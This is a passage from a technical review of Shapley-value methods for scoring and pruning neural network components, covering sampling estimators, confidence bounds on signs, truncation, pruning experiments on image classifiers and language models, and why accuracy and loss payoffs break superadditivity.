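A component's marginal contributions vary partly with the size of the coalition it joins, because contributions to small, collapsed subnetworks are close to zero. Stratified sampling estimates the mean contribution separately for each size and averages these means, so differences between sizes no longer add to the error. *Relation-Stratified Sampling for Shapley Values Estimation in Relational Databases* (2025) describes Neyman allocation, which gives more samples to the sizes where contributions vary more. In a network that collapses early, it would assign few samples to small coalitions. This avoids much of the computation that truncation avoids, without assuming that the contributions are zero.

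*Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (2026) uses similar stratified sampling for the layers of large language models, drawing a fixed number of subnetworks for each chosen number of retained layers. The payoff is the original model's perplexity divided by the subnetwork's, where perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text.

Kolpaczki and colleagues' algorithm, SVARM, does without marginal contributions. It uses the fact that a Shapley value is a difference between two averages,

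$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}[v(S \cup \{i\})] - \mathbb{E}[v(S)],$$

where $S$ is a random coalition without $i$, drawn with the weights in Shapley's formula. One measured coalition can update the first average for all its members, and another can update the second average for everyone outside it. With a budget of $T$ measurements, the variance is at most of order $\log n/(T-n)$, against $n/T$ for permutation sampling.

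These bounds omit constants that matter for networks. SVARM's error depends on how much the payoffs themselves vary, while permutation sampling's depends on how much marginal contributions vary. With 144 attention heads, a standard deviation of 0.2 for payoffs and 0.02 for marginal contributions, permutation sampling has a variance of about $0.058/T$ and SVARM has one of about $0.89/T$, fifteen times as much. Kolpaczki and colleagues' stratified version groups coalitions by size, which should help here because payoffs vary less among coalitions of the same size. It also uses every sampled coalition to update every player's estimate.

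Another family of estimators fits a simple model to the measured payoffs and computes the Shapley values of that model. KernelSHAP fits one coefficient per player by weighted least squares, and the coefficients are the estimates. *PolySHAP* (2026) adds terms for interactions between players. It also proves that if KernelSHAP measures every sampled coalition together with its complement (all the other players), it gives the same estimates as a model with pairwise interactions.

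The reason that complements help is visible in another form of Shapley's formula:

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{v(S) - v(N \setminus S)}{n \binom{n-1}{|S|-1}}.$$

Shapley values depend only on the difference in payoff between each coalition and its complement, and *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) fits its model to these differences alone. The gain may be small for large networks. If a network stops working after losing a fifth of its filters, at least one coalition in every pair won't work, because it lacks at least half the filters, and researchers could fill in its payoff without measuring it.

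All these methods fix in advance how they draw coalitions. *ShaplEIG* (2026) instead chooses each coalition based on earlier results. It uses a Gaussian process to predict every unmeasured payoff and the uncertainty of each prediction, then measures the coalition expected to reveal most about the Shapley values. The calculations between measurements can take hours or days. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) cuts that overhead by a factor of up to 1,634 by modelling only the differences in payoff between complementary coalitions and updating the model less often. On average, it beats non-adaptive methods for the same computing time when each measurement takes at least a tenth of a second and a few thousand measurements are enough. That would suit a game between layers, and perhaps one between 144 heads, but a few thousand measurements are too few to complete one order of the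 17,216 filters in Inception-v3.

### How many samples the sign needs

Rough estimates are enough to find the most important components, but deleting every component with a negative value requires the correct signs. Sampling error can flip the sign of a value close to zero, and Ghorbani and Zou found that most filters have such values.

Suppose that a component's Shapley value is −0.001 and its marginal contributions have a standard deviation of 0.02. A 95 percent confidence interval reaches $1.96 \times 0.02/\sqrt{m}$ to either side of the estimate. It excludes zero if this distance is below 0.001, so

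$$m > \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.02}{0.001}\right)^2 \approx 1{,}540.$$

In a game with 144 heads, sampling 1,540 orders takes about 222,000 measurements. The calculation assumes that the estimate equals the true value of −0.001, but half the time the estimate will be closer to zero and the interval will include zero. An 80 percent chance of detecting that the value is negative requires about 3,140 orders.

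Testing many components produces false alarms. If all 144 heads had a true value of zero, we would still expect three or four to have a 95 percent interval entirely below zero.

Held and Yang (2022), in *Shapley Head Pruning*, made the sign the basis of their method. They looked for attention heads that harm XLM-R, a language model trained on many languages, when it works in a particular one. The payoff was accuracy on 512 examples, minus the accuracy with all 144 heads removed. They used an empirical Bernstein bound, which makes no assumption that the estimates follow a bell curve. If $\hat\mu$ is the mean of $t$ sampled contributions, $\mu$ the true mean and $\sigma_t$ the observed standard deviation, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

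$$|\hat\mu - \mu| \le \sigma_t\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(3/\delta)}{t}} + \frac{3R\ln(3/\delta)}{t}.$$

The first term reflects the observed variation. The second accounts for rare but large contributions that the sample may have missed, and $R$ limits how large these can be. Held and Yang stop sampling a head once its lower bound is above zero, and delete it if its upper bound is below zero.

With their settings, $R = 1$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the range term is about 0.010 after 1,000 samples, so a head's estimate must be below −0.010 before they can delete it, even if its contributions never vary. For comparison, the model's accuracy on English is 84.1 percent in a task with three possible answers. If removing every head lowers it to one third, the average Shapley value per head is only 0.0035. For the component with a value of −0.001 and a standard deviation of 0.02, the whole bound shrinks to 0.001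 after about 17,000 samples, eleven times the number in the simpler calculation. The method is therefore likely to miss mildly harmful heads, but it applies a strict test before deleting any head.

Held and Yang set $R = 1$ because the model's worst possible performance is zero. That is the range of the accuracy, but the inequality needs the range of a marginal contribution, which is a difference between two accuracies and can lie anywhere from −1 to 1. *Spectral-Spatial Interpretation* (2026) defines $R$ for a similar bound as the width of the interval that contains the contributions, which is 2 here. Ghorbani and Zou also set $R = 1$, arguing that removing a filter can't raise or lower accuracy by more than 100 percent, but that also gives an interval of width 2.

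With $R = 2$, the range term is 0.020 after 1,000 samples, and the bound for the example takes about 29,000 samples to reach 0.001. The error probably does little harm in practice. If every subnetwork's accuracy lies between 1/3 and 0.85, every contribution lies within ±0.52, so the width of the range is in fact close to 1.

The stopping rule also weakens the guarantee. The inequality holds for a number of samples fixed in advance, so checking it repeatedly with the same $\delta$ makes each head more likely to pass by chance, unless the procedure divides $\delta$ among the checks.

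Held and Yang found the same set of negative heads in three separate runs, which suggests that the random orders had little effect on the result. But their intervals don't account for the choice of the 512 examples. Classifying one more example correctly raises accuracy by 0.002, twice the value in the calculation above. If a head's Shapley values for single examples have a standard deviation of 0.05, their mean over 512 examples has a standard error of 0.0022, and sampling more orders doesn't reduce it. Ghorbani and Zou draw a new batch of 128 images at each iteration from a pool of 25,000. This makes each sampled contribution noisier, but the average approaches the value for the whole pool.

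### What truncation changes

Held and Yang also cut each order short once fewer than half of the heads remained, to give more weight to a head's effect when most of the network is present. Even with this shortcut, their method took about 100 times as much computation as a gradient-based score and ran for several days on one GPU.

More samples don't bring a truncated estimate closer to the Shapley value, because it is an estimate of something else. Let $c_i(s)$ be the average marginal contribution of head $i$ to coalitions of $s$ other heads. The Shapley value is the mean of $c_i(s)$ over all sizes from 0 to $n-1$. For an even number of heads, the truncated score is

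$$\tau_i = \frac{2}{n}\sum_{s=n/2}^{n-1} c_i(s).$$

With 144 heads, the score averages a head's contributions only over subnetworks in which 72 to 143 of the other heads are working. Counting the omitted contributions as zeros would halve the score but not change its sign. A negative score means that the head does harm on average when at least half of the other heads are working.

Truncation can change the sign of a component's score. In the three-component example, component C adds on average 0, −0.15 and 0.05 to coalitions of zero, one and two others, so its Shapley value is the mean of these, −0.033. Held and Yang's rule requires at least two of the three components to remain, so only C's contribution to coalitions of two others counts, and its score is 0.05. If the rule allowed one more removal, the score would be the mean of −0.15 and 0.05, which is −0.05.

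The positive score of 0.05 is the better guide to whether to delete C alone, since the full network is less accurate without C. But truncation understates the scores of backup components, as an early collapse does. Stopping halfway through each order halves the score of P, one of the two interchangeable components, relative to that of a component that contributes equally to every coalition.

Ghorbani and Zou's truncation stops measurement when accuracy falls below a threshold, regardless of how many filters are left. Their threshold for Inception-v3 was 20 percent, so up to 20 percentage points of the network's accuracy are not credited to any filter. A filter that would have lifted a subnetwork back above the threshold also gets no credit, because measurement has already stopped.

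For SqueezeNet, which labels faces by gender, the truncation threshold is 60 percent accuracy. The test images are split 60 to 40 between the two classes, so a network that has lost enough filters to give every face the same label scores either 60 or 40 percent. Removing one more filter may switch that label and change accuracy by 20 points, although the network doesn't distinguish the classes before or after. Full permutation sampling would include these jumps in the filters' values, but truncation leaves most of them out.

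## What the rankings predict when components are removed

Researchers now use Shapley values to decide which layers of a large language model to delete. *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* measures the performance of a limited number of subnetworks and trains a second, much smaller network on the results. This surrogate takes a list with a 1 or 0 for each layer and predicts how well the model would do with only the layers marked 1. Sampling the surrogate takes little compute, so the method uses its predictions to estimate each layer's Shapley value and ranks the layers by these estimates. The quality of the ranking is limited by the quality of the predictions, most of which are for subnetworks that nobody has measured.

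*Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models* (2025) keeps all the layers but removes a different share of the weights from each, according to the layer's Shapley value. Many other pruning methods remove the same share from every layer. Deleting whole layers requires only that the Shapley values put the layers in the correct order, but setting a share for each layer may also depend on how far apart the values are.

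Both methods assume that removing a high-scoring component does a lot of damage and that removing a low-scoring one does little. The obvious test is to remove components in order of their values and compare the damage with that from removing them at random or by a score that takes less compute. Much of the evidence from such tests comes from image classifiers. The test checks only the order of the values. Subtracting 0.01 from every value would turn some positive values negative but leave the order, and so the result, unchanged.

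### Removing the highest-scoring filters

Ghorbani and Zou removed the Inception-v3 filters with the highest Shapley values for accuracy. Test accuracy fell from 74 percent to 38 percent after ten filters, to 8 percent after twenty and to chance level after thirty. Removing twenty filters at random did not change accuracy. Random removal breaks the network only after about a tenth of all the filters are gone, so removing the top thirty does as much damage as removing some 1,700 at random.

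The filters' positions in the network may explain part of this contrast. Many of the hundred highest-scoring filters are in early layers, which feed all the later ones, so even a crude ranking that favoured early layers might beat random choice. Drawing the random filters from the same layers would have been a stricter comparison. Ghorbani and Zou also compared their ranking with neuron conductance, a score based on gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes inside the network. Bringing accuracy down to chance took twice as many removals when filters were ranked by conductance.

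When they looked for filters that matter for a single class, they excluded the 20 percent of filters that contributed most to overall accuracy. For carousels, removing the ten top-ranked remaining filters reduced recognition to 20 percent, and removing the top twenty reduced it to 8 percent. When conductance was used to rank the filters, the figures were 64 and 40 percent. Only 25 carousel images were left for testing, so 8 percent is two images, but a gap of eight to eleven images between the methods is hard to attribute to chance. Overall accuracy stayed intact, as expected, because the filters it most depends on had been excluded.

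Ghorbani and Zou tested both ends of the ranking on the version of SqueezeNet trained with dropout. Removing the thirty top-ranked filters ruined its performance, but removing almost half of its filters, starting with the lowest-ranked, did not.

### Repairing a network by removing filters

If the payoff measures a fault, or is low because of one, the ranking can identify filters whose removal might reduce the fault. Ghorbani and Zou tried this on a SqueezeNet model that labels faces by gender. The model did badly on black women in PPB, a set of photographs that represents black and white women and men equally. Ghorbani and Zou computed the filters' Shapley values for accuracy on half of PPB, removed the filters with the most negative values and tested the model on the other half.

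Accuracy on black women rose from 54.7 to 81.9 percent, and average accuracy on PPB rose from 84.9 to 91.7 percent. Accuracy on the network's original test data dropped only a little. Ranking filters by conductance and removing 105 of them raised the PPB average to 88.7 percent, a smaller gain than the Shapley ranking achieved by removing far fewer filters.

If the four groups are equal in size, the 27.2-point gain for black women alone would raise average accuracy by 6.8 points, which is the entire reported gain. White women also improved substantially, so accuracy on men probably fell.

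The second repair, on Inception-v3, used the payoff for attacks that make tiny changes to images, so a high Shapley value means the filter helps the attacker. Removing the top sixteen filters cut the attack's success rate from nearly 100 percent to 0.1 percent, and the network again recognized many of the altered images. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 74 to 67 percent. When filters were ranked by conductance instead, twenty had to be removed for the same protection, and accuracy fell to 53.2 percent.

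The experiment identifies filters that one particular attack relied on. Some of these seem to matter for other attacks as well, since removing the filters reduced the success rate of attacks designed on other networks by 37 percent on average. Ghorbani and Zou do not present the removal as a defence against an attacker who knows which filters are gone, because that attacker can design new alterations for the repaired network.

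### Removing the lowest-scoring units

Pruning starts from the other end of the ranking. Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2020), in *Shapley Values as a Principled Metric for Structured Network Pruning*, begin with a network small enough to check by hand. It finds the larger of two non-negative numbers using the identity

$$\max(x_1, x_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\max(0, x_2 - x_1) + \tfrac{1}{2}\max(0, x_1 - x_2) + \tfrac{1}{2}\max(0, x_1 + x_2).$$

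Units 1, 2 and 3 compute the three terms. Unit 4 also responds to the inputs, but its outgoing weight is zero, so it is the only unit whose deletion does no harm.

Simple scores fail on this network. The size of a unit's weights and the share of inputs for which it is active do not reflect what later layers do with its output, so neither identifies unit 4 as useless. Scores based on the gradient of the loss make all four units look useless, because the network is always right and its loss is at a minimum for every input, where the gradient is zero.

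If the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 10 and the loss is the mean squared error, removing all the units raises the loss from 0 to 50. The Shapley values divide this increase into 6.25 each for units 1 and 2, 37.5 for unit 3 and 0 for unit 4. This ranking gives the right order for removal, but removing unit 1 alone raises the loss by only 2.08, a third of its Shapley value, because removing it adds more to the loss when unit 3 is missing too. A pruning experiment on this network would therefore confirm the order, but not that removing unit 1 raises the loss by 6.25.

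Ancona and colleagues then tested larger networks without retraining them. They took one layer at a time, removed its units one by one, starting with the lowest-ranked, and recorded how much the test loss had risen after each removal. The table gives the total rise over all layers, divided by the number of units. A lower figure means that removing units in that order raised the loss less.

| Ranking | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | CIFAR-10 (small photographs) |
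|---|---|---|
| Share of inputs for which the unit is active | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Weight size | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| Gradient | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Gradient times activation | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| Random | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| Shapley | 0.11 | 0.31 |

On CIFAR-10, removing units by weight size or either of the two gradient scores does barely less damage than removing them at random, while the Shapley ranking does about a third less. Ancona and colleagues computed a Shapley value for each test example and ranked the units by the mean plus twice the standard deviation, rather than by the ordinary Shapley value, because a unit could help greatly on some examples and do great harm on others. Under this rule, a unit with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 scores 1.0 and outranks a unit with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, which scores 0.7. They report that the rule gave significantly better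 results than the plain mean. Their experiments are therefore better evidence for the single-example values than for the values of average loss, which would reverse the order of the two units above.

They also pruned several layers of VGG16, an image classifier, using only 100 examples to compute the scores. The Shapley ranking did best on both CIFAR-10 and a dataset of bird photographs, at both levels of pruning. Random choice came second for light pruning on CIFAR-10 but did poorly on the bird photographs, where the product of gradient and activation came second.

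Another of their experiments used the sign of the Shapley values as well as their order. They computed the values for units in untrained networks with random weights, then deleted every unit with a negative value. Accuracy in the best of these networks rose from about 10 percent, the level of guessing, to 50 percent on handwritten digits and 23 percent on CIFAR-10. The deleted units were evidently harmful as a group, although some of them may have been useful individually.

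### Why one ranking cannot suit every target

Suppose a network has the redundant components P and Q, either of which raises accuracy from 0.50 to 0.90, and an independent component D that always adds another 0.05. The complete network has an accuracy of 0.95. The Shapley values are 0.20 for P, 0.20 for Q and 0.05 for D, while the leave-one-out effects are 0, 0 and 0.05.

The leave-one-out ranking is better for deleting one component. Following it means deleting P or Q, which leaves accuracy unchanged, whereas following the Shapley ranking means deleting D, which lowers accuracy to 0.90. The Shapley ranking is better for deleting two components, because it selects D and one of the pair, and accuracy stays at 0.90. The leave-one-out ranking selects both P and Q, which lowers accuracy to 0.55. Measuring the leave-one-out effects again after the first deletion avoids this mistake, because Q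 has a large effect once P is gone.

In *Shapley Pruning for Neural Network Compression*, Adamczewski, Li and van Gool (2024) compared node rankings with the best choices in two layers of a small digit classifier. For each number of nodes from one to five, they found the set whose removal did the least damage and the set most worth keeping. They scored each ranking by its overlap with these sets, where 1 is a perfect match. The best set of two need not contain the best set of one, so even an ideal ranking can score below 1.

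| Task | Leave-one-out | Exact Shapley | Shapley from sampled orders | Best possible ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove from 10 nodes | 0.916 | 0.944 | 0.918 | 1.000 |
| Keep from 10 nodes | 0.702 | 0.688 | 0.676 | 0.874 |
| Remove from 20 nodes | 0.330 | not computed | 0.372 | 0.740 |
| Keep from 20 nodes | 0.332 | not computed | 0.452 | 0.600 |

Adamczewski and colleagues conclude that the exact Shapley ranking comes closest to the ideal, but leave-one-out scored slightly higher for choosing which of the ten nodes to keep. In the larger layer, the sampled Shapley ranking beat leave-one-out on both tasks, but for removal its overlap was only half that of the ideal ranking. Overlap is a strict measure, because removing either of two quite different sets of nodes may do almost equally little damage.

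Updating the ranking during pruning can make a large difference. In *Using Cooperative Game Theory to Prune Neural Networks*, Diaz-Ortiz, Kempinski and colleagues (2023) pruned the fully connected part of LeNet5, another digit classifier, without retraining it. They compared the Shapley value with the Banzhaf index, which gives every coalition the same weight, and with a version of that index that samples coalitions close to the target size of 22.5 percent of the neurons.

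Ranking the neurons once and keeping the best gave 58.5 percent accuracy at that size. Recomputing the scores after each small round of deletions raised accuracy to 87.1 percent. Starting with no neurons and adding the best ones in rounds raised it to 91.6 percent with a similar amount of computation. All of these rankings beat pruning by weight size and by the product of weight and gradient.

No index was best throughout. When neurons were ranked only once, the Shapley value did better than random choice but worse than the index based on coalitions sampled near the target size. When neurons were ranked repeatedly, the Shapley value did much better than that index. This makes sense if each round removes only a few neurons, because the ranking then needs to reflect a neuron's effect in the current network, which is still much larger than the target size. On two text classifiers, the Shapley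 value did better than the Banzhaf index and the weight-based scores.

The advantage disappeared on AlexNet, a larger image classifier, where both weight-based methods did slightly better. Diaz-Ortiz and colleagues had to score each layer separately and use weight size to decide how many neurons to keep in each. They suspect that inaccurate estimates partly caused the weaker result. Scoring the whole network at once did even worse. Their method moved slightly ahead at some sizes when they estimated the scores on the test data, but they discount this as overfitting.

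### Retraining after pruning

Engineers usually retrain a network after pruning it, which can hide a bad choice of components to remove. Ancona and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks, given enough data and time, recovered equally well whether components were pruned by importance score or at random. In their own experiments, the differences between rankings shrank as they used more data for retraining.

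The ranking also made little difference in Stier and colleagues' digit classifier until only about twelve hidden neurons were left. Below that number, the Shapley ranking kept accuracy higher than weight size or random choice did. Their explanation is that other neurons can take over a deleted neuron's function while the network has spare capacity.

Retraining also makes it hard to say how much the surviving neurons contributed. Stier and colleagues looked for the smallest network that stayed above 90 percent accuracy. Pruning by Shapley value in small steps left 7.0 neurons on average, and larger steps left 9.4. But networks they trained from scratch with six hidden neurons had a mean accuracy of 90.6 percent. The ranking was a quick way to find a suitable size without training many networks, but the neurons it selected gave the small network no visible advantage over neurons trained from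 scratch.

Adamczewski and Park (2019), in *Neuron ranking*, offer evidence that doesn't depend on retraining. They compared the Shapley ranking with one from "importance switches", adjustable weights on a layer's outputs that are trained while the rest of the network stays fixed. In one layer of 25 neurons, both methods picked the same top five, which would happen by chance about once in 53,000 times. In a layer of 100 neurons trained on clothing images, the two top-ten lists shared only three neurons, compared with one expected by chance. Adamczewski and Park suggest that inexact Shapley estimates may explain some of the disagreement in large layers.

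They then pruned and retrained the digit classifier down to about 17,000 parameters, fewer than were left by any of the methods they compared it with. They did not prune the same number of neurons at random and retrain, so we can't tell how much of the result is due to the quality of the ranking and how much to the network's ability to recover.

The later compression results of Adamczewski and colleagues can be roughly compared with random choice, because their tables include a method based on random channel pruning. Both methods involve retraining. On ResNet-50, a large image classifier, the two had almost the same error, 25.20 percent for Shapley pruning and 25.22 percent for the random method, but Shapley pruning removed 58 percent of the computation and the random method 49 percent. On the smaller ResNet-56, the random method had the lower error, 6.52 percent against 6.82 percent, and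 its pruned network had about the same number of parameters but used a third more computation. Both errors were below the unpruned network's 7.05 percent. The Shapley figures are the best from three ways of estimating the values, which slightly favors that method.

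## Which conditions accuracy and loss break

Stier restates the three conditions that Shapley placed on a payoff in 1953. The empty coalition must be worth zero. Only finitely many players may affect the payoff, and any network has finitely many components. The payoff must also be superadditive, which accuracy and loss generally are not. A ranking from a game outside Shapley's original theory can still be useful for pruning.

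### Monotone and superadditive payoffs

A payoff is monotone if adding players never lowers it:

$$v(S) \le v(T) \quad \text{whenever } S \subseteq T.$$

It is superadditive if two coalitions with no members in common are worth at least as much together as the sum of their worths apart:

$$v(S \cup T) \ge v(S) + v(T) \quad \text{whenever } S \cap T = \varnothing.$$

A payoff can be monotone without being superadditive. Stier and colleagues illustrate the Shapley value with three players who sell a product. A alone earns 1, B alone earns 2 and C alone earns 2. A and B together earn 4, A and C earn 3, B and C earn 3, and all three earn 5. Adding a player never lowers the earnings, so the payoff is monotone. But B and C earn only 3 together, less than the total of 4 they earn separately, so it is not superadditive.

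A superadditive payoff has to be monotone if no coalition has a negative payoff, but not otherwise. If $S$ is a subset of $T$, superadditivity gives $v(T) \ge v(S) + v(T \setminus S)$, and when $v(T \setminus S) \ge 0$, this implies $v(T) \ge v(S)$. *Shapley-like values without symmetry* (2018) relies on this implication in games where every payoff is 0 or 1.

A baseline-subtracted payoff can be negative, because some subnetworks do worse than the network with every player removed. Ghorbani and Zou imagine two neurons where the network does well with both or neither, and worse with only one. Suppose accuracy is 0.80 with both or neither and 0.70 with one. Each neuron alone then has a payoff of −0.10, and the pair has a payoff of 0. This payoff is superadditive, because 0 is more than −0.20, the sum of the separate payoffs, but it is not monotone, because adding the first neuron lowers it.

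### Why game theorists assume superadditivity

In the usual interpretation, $v(S)$ is what the members of $S$ can earn by themselves and then divide. The standard reason for assuming superadditivity is that joining forces gives groups new options without taking any away. If one firm earns 3 million and another earns 4 million, they can merge and carry on as before, so the merged firm should earn at least 7 million.

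Textbook games tend to be superadditive. In the game that Stier describes for the United Nations Security Council, a coalition is worth 1 if it has at least nine of the fifteen members, including all five permanent ones, and 0 otherwise. Two coalitions without a common member can't both include the permanent members, so they can't both be worth 1. In the glove game, only one player makes left-hand gloves, so the game is superadditive for the same reason.

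A set of network components can't keep operating independently when other components are added. Researchers measure $v(S)$ and $v(T)$ in separate runs, each with the other set absent. When both sets are active, the network combines their signals into a single answer for each image. It can't use $S$ alone for the images $S$ classifies better and $T$ alone for the rest, and $S$ can't be isolated from the changes $T$ makes to its inputs. A particular network may still have a superadditive payoff, but this has to be measured.

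### The baseline of accuracy

Raw accuracy breaks Shapley's condition that the empty coalition has value zero. It also breaks superadditivity, because when $S$ and $T$ are both empty the inequality becomes $m(\varnothing) \ge 2m(\varnothing)$, which is false whenever the baseline $m(\varnothing)$ is positive. Subtracting the baseline solves both problems.

Adamczewski and Park use raw validation accuracy as the payoff but treat the empty coalition as worth 0. If they computed the values that way, the first neuron in each order received credit for the baseline accuracy $m(\varnothing)$ as well as its own contribution. Each of the $n$ neurons comes first in $1/n$ of the orders, so every Shapley value would be too high by $m(\varnothing)/n$.

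Adding the same amount to every value leaves the ranking unchanged. In a layer of 25 neurons with ten equally common classes, the amount is only 0.004, but in the three-component example it is $0.50/3 \approx 0.167$, which raises C's value from −0.033 to 0.133. Anyone who deletes components with negative values therefore needs to subtract the baseline.

Stier and colleagues do subtract the baseline, but they assume that with $k$ classes it lies above $1/k$, because a model should do better than random guessing. That is reasonable to expect of the trained network, but not of one with all its players removed. In their own digit classifier, removing all the players removes the only hidden layer, so no information about the image reaches the output and the network gives every image the same label. Its accuracy is then the share of test images with that label.

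That share is $1/k$ if the classes are equally common, and otherwise it is above $1/k$ for some labels and below it for others. The standard test set of 10,000 handwritten digits has 1,135 ones and 892 fives, so the baseline ranges from 8.9 to 11.4 percent, depending on which label the empty network gives.

The difference can be much larger with two classes. Once Ghorbani and Zou's SqueezeNet gives every face the same label, its accuracy is 60 or 40 percent, depending on the label, and 40 percent is below the chance level of 50. The complete network's accuracy is 98 percent, so the Shapley values of the filters add up to 38 points if the baseline is 60 percent and 58 points if it is 40 percent.

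The payoff formula works with any baseline, so it doesn't need the assumption that the baseline is at chance. But the values shouldn't be read as shares of the network's performance above chance, because the baseline can be well above chance if parts of the network that are not players still contribute to its performance.

### One right answer cannot count twice

Accuracy cannot exceed 1, so the baseline-subtracted payoff cannot exceed $1 - m(\varnothing)$. If two separate sets of components each achieve more than half of this maximum, their payoffs add up to more than the maximum, and superadditivity fails. This happens with the redundant components P and Q. Either one alone gains 0.40 of a possible 0.50, and both together still gain 0.40, while superadditivity would require at least 0.80.

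Superadditivity can also fail well below the ceiling. In the three-component example, A and B each gain 0.20, less than half of the possible 0.50, but together they gain 0.30 rather than 0.40 because accuracy counts each test example only once. On a test set of 100 examples, A alone gets 20 more right than the baseline network, and so does B. If the two together keep every example that either gained alone and add no others, a joint gain of 30 means that 10 of the examples A gained are also among those B gained.

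This kind of failure is less common in games whose players are all the parts of a large network. Inception-v3 breaks down after losing about a tenth of its filters at random, and Ghorbani and Zou found that SqueezeNet breaks down after losing about a fifth. If either network were split into two random halves, neither half would work, so both payoffs would be close to zero and their sum would be far below the maximum payoff.

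Even if a carefully chosen half of a network's components works on its own, the other half might not. The low-ranked filters that could be removed from the dropout-trained SqueezeNet would probably achieve little by themselves, because they don't include the thirty top-ranked filters the network needs.

Redundancy alone is not enough to break superadditivity. The two makers of right-hand gloves are redundant, but neither can sell a pair without the maker of left-hand gloves. Similarly, backup components in a network usually depend on shared parts, such as the early layers that supply their inputs. If those shared parts are players, a backup component contributes nothing on its own.

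When the players all come from one part of the network, the rest of the network is always present, so each redundant component can do the whole job by itself. Diaz-Ortiz and colleagues played such a game in the fully connected part of LeNet5 and found that 22.5 percent of the neurons were enough for 91.6 percent accuracy. If the baseline is 10 percent, those neurons gained 81.6 of a possible 90 points. Superadditivity fails if the other 77.5 percent of the neurons reach more than 18.4 percent accuracy by themselves, because their gain would then exceed the remaining 8.4 points.

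### When adding a component lowers accuracy

In the three-component example, A alone has an accuracy of 0.70, but A and C together have 0.55. The payoff drops from 0.20 to 0.05 when C joins, so it is not monotone.

This also happens in real networks. When Ghorbani and Zou removed the harmful filters from their face classifier, its average accuracy on the balanced set of photographs rose by 6.8 points. The complete network was therefore not the best coalition, at least on those photographs.

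The same removal slightly lowered accuracy on test images from the collection that supplied the training data. This makes sense, because training adjusts all the components together to do well on such images. It doesn't adjust them for other data, so harmful components are probably more common when the payoff is measured on a new population or a new task.

Stier and colleagues point out that knowing the highest payoff in such a game requires measuring every coalition. If the payoff were monotone, measuring the complete network would be enough.

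Stier later argued that neural networks come close to being monotone. Adding a particular component may lower accuracy, but larger subnetworks do better on average, a property he calls semi-monotonicity. If $\bar v(s)$ is the average payoff of all coalitions with $s$ members, the claim is that

$$\bar v(s+1) \ge \bar v(s)$$

for every size $s$. He presents this as a hypothesis based on his experiments and says that it still lacks a proof.

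The difference $\bar v(s+1) - \bar v(s)$ is the average marginal contribution to coalitions of size $s$, taken over all the components that could join them. Semi-monotonicity therefore requires only that components don't lower the payoff on average at each coalition size, and some may lower it every time they join. The three-component example just meets this requirement, with average payoffs of 0, 0.133, 0.133 and 0.35 for sizes zero to three, even though C lowers the payoff sharply when it joins A or B alone.

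### What accuracy leaves out

Accuracy depends only on whether the network gives the right answer the highest probability. Suppose that a component in a two-class network raises the probability of the right answer from 0.60 to 0.95 on every example and in every coalition. It never changes an answer, so when accuracy is the payoff, it is a null player and its Shapley value is zero. A component that raises the probability only from 0.49 to 0.51 turns every wrong answer into a right one and gets full credit.

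This may be what a user wants if their application uses only the top label, because the extra confidence has no effect on it. But a component whose Shapley value is zero when accuracy is the payoff can still affect the network's output.

### Loss as a payoff

Most classifiers and language models learn by minimizing cross-entropy loss. If $p_j$ is the probability that the network gives to the right answer on example $j$, the mean loss over $M$ examples is

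$$\ell = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \ln p_j,$$

measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Giving the right answer a probability of 1 costs nothing, and the cost grows as the probability falls. Loss therefore distinguishes 0.60 from 0.95, which cost 0.511 and 0.051 nats.

Lower loss is better, so using raw loss as the payoff reverses the sign of every Shapley value. For networks that predict numbers, Stier defines the payoff as the mean squared error, which is a loss, but in the same discussion describes pruning as removing components with low values. Following both literally would remove the most useful components first.

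In Ancona and colleagues' small network for finding the larger of two numbers, the most useful unit would have the lowest value, −37.5. The pruning rule would remove that unit first, raising the loss from 0 to about 29.2, and would remove the useless unit last.

The usable payoff is the reduction in loss,

$$v(S) = \ell(\varnothing) - \ell(S),$$

which is zero for the empty coalition and positive for any subnetwork with a lower loss than the empty one. Since loss is never negative, this payoff has a ceiling of $\ell(\varnothing)$. Superadditivity therefore fails if two separate sets of components each remove more than half of the initial loss. The payoff isn't monotone either, because a component can make the right answer less probable.

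### Components that only add evidence

Loss can break superadditivity even if the components neither duplicate nor interfere with each other. Suppose a network chooses between two classes, and its evidence for the right answer is measured by the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the right answer's probability to the wrong answer's. The network is right if the log-odds are above zero. Two components each add 1 to the log-odds, whether or not the other is present. Without them, the log-odds are −1.5 on the first image and −0.5 on the second.

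| Starting log-odds | Gain in accuracy, one component | Gain in accuracy, both | Reduction in loss, one component | Reduction in loss, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.73 | 1.23 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Mean of the two images | 0.5 | 1 | 0.61 | 1.00 |

Accuracy makes the components look complementary on the first image and redundant on the second, although they do the same thing on both. The results differ because the two images are at different distances from the point where the model's answer changes. Averaged over both images, the accuracy gain from the components together equals the sum of their separate gains.

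The reductions in loss aren't additive on either image. Each further unit of evidence lowers the loss by less than the one before, because the loss levels off towards zero. Two components that each contribute evidence for the right answer in this way always reduce the loss by less together than the sum of their separate reductions, which breaks superadditivity on every example where both help.

### Loss has no upper limit

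Cross-entropy loss has no upper bound, so the reduction in loss has no lower bound. A network that guesses uniformly among ten classes has a loss of $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$ nats. A network that gives the right class a probability of 0.001 has a loss of 6.91, and at one in a million the loss is 13.8. Baseline-subtracted accuracy, however, cannot fall below $-m(\varnothing)$. Stier and colleagues warn that unbounded error values may be undesirable for later analysis, and they use accuracy.

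A few very bad subnetworks can therefore determine the sign of an average. Suppose that a component lowers the loss by 0.04 nats in 99 out of 100 orders. In the remaining order, it turns a uniform guess into a confident mistake and raises the loss from 2.30 to 6.91. Its average contribution is

$$\frac{99 \times 0.04 - 4.61}{100} \approx -0.0065.$$

The component helps in 99 percent of the orders, but its Shapley value is negative. If accuracy were the payoff, adding the component in the one bad order could lower the payoff by at most 1.

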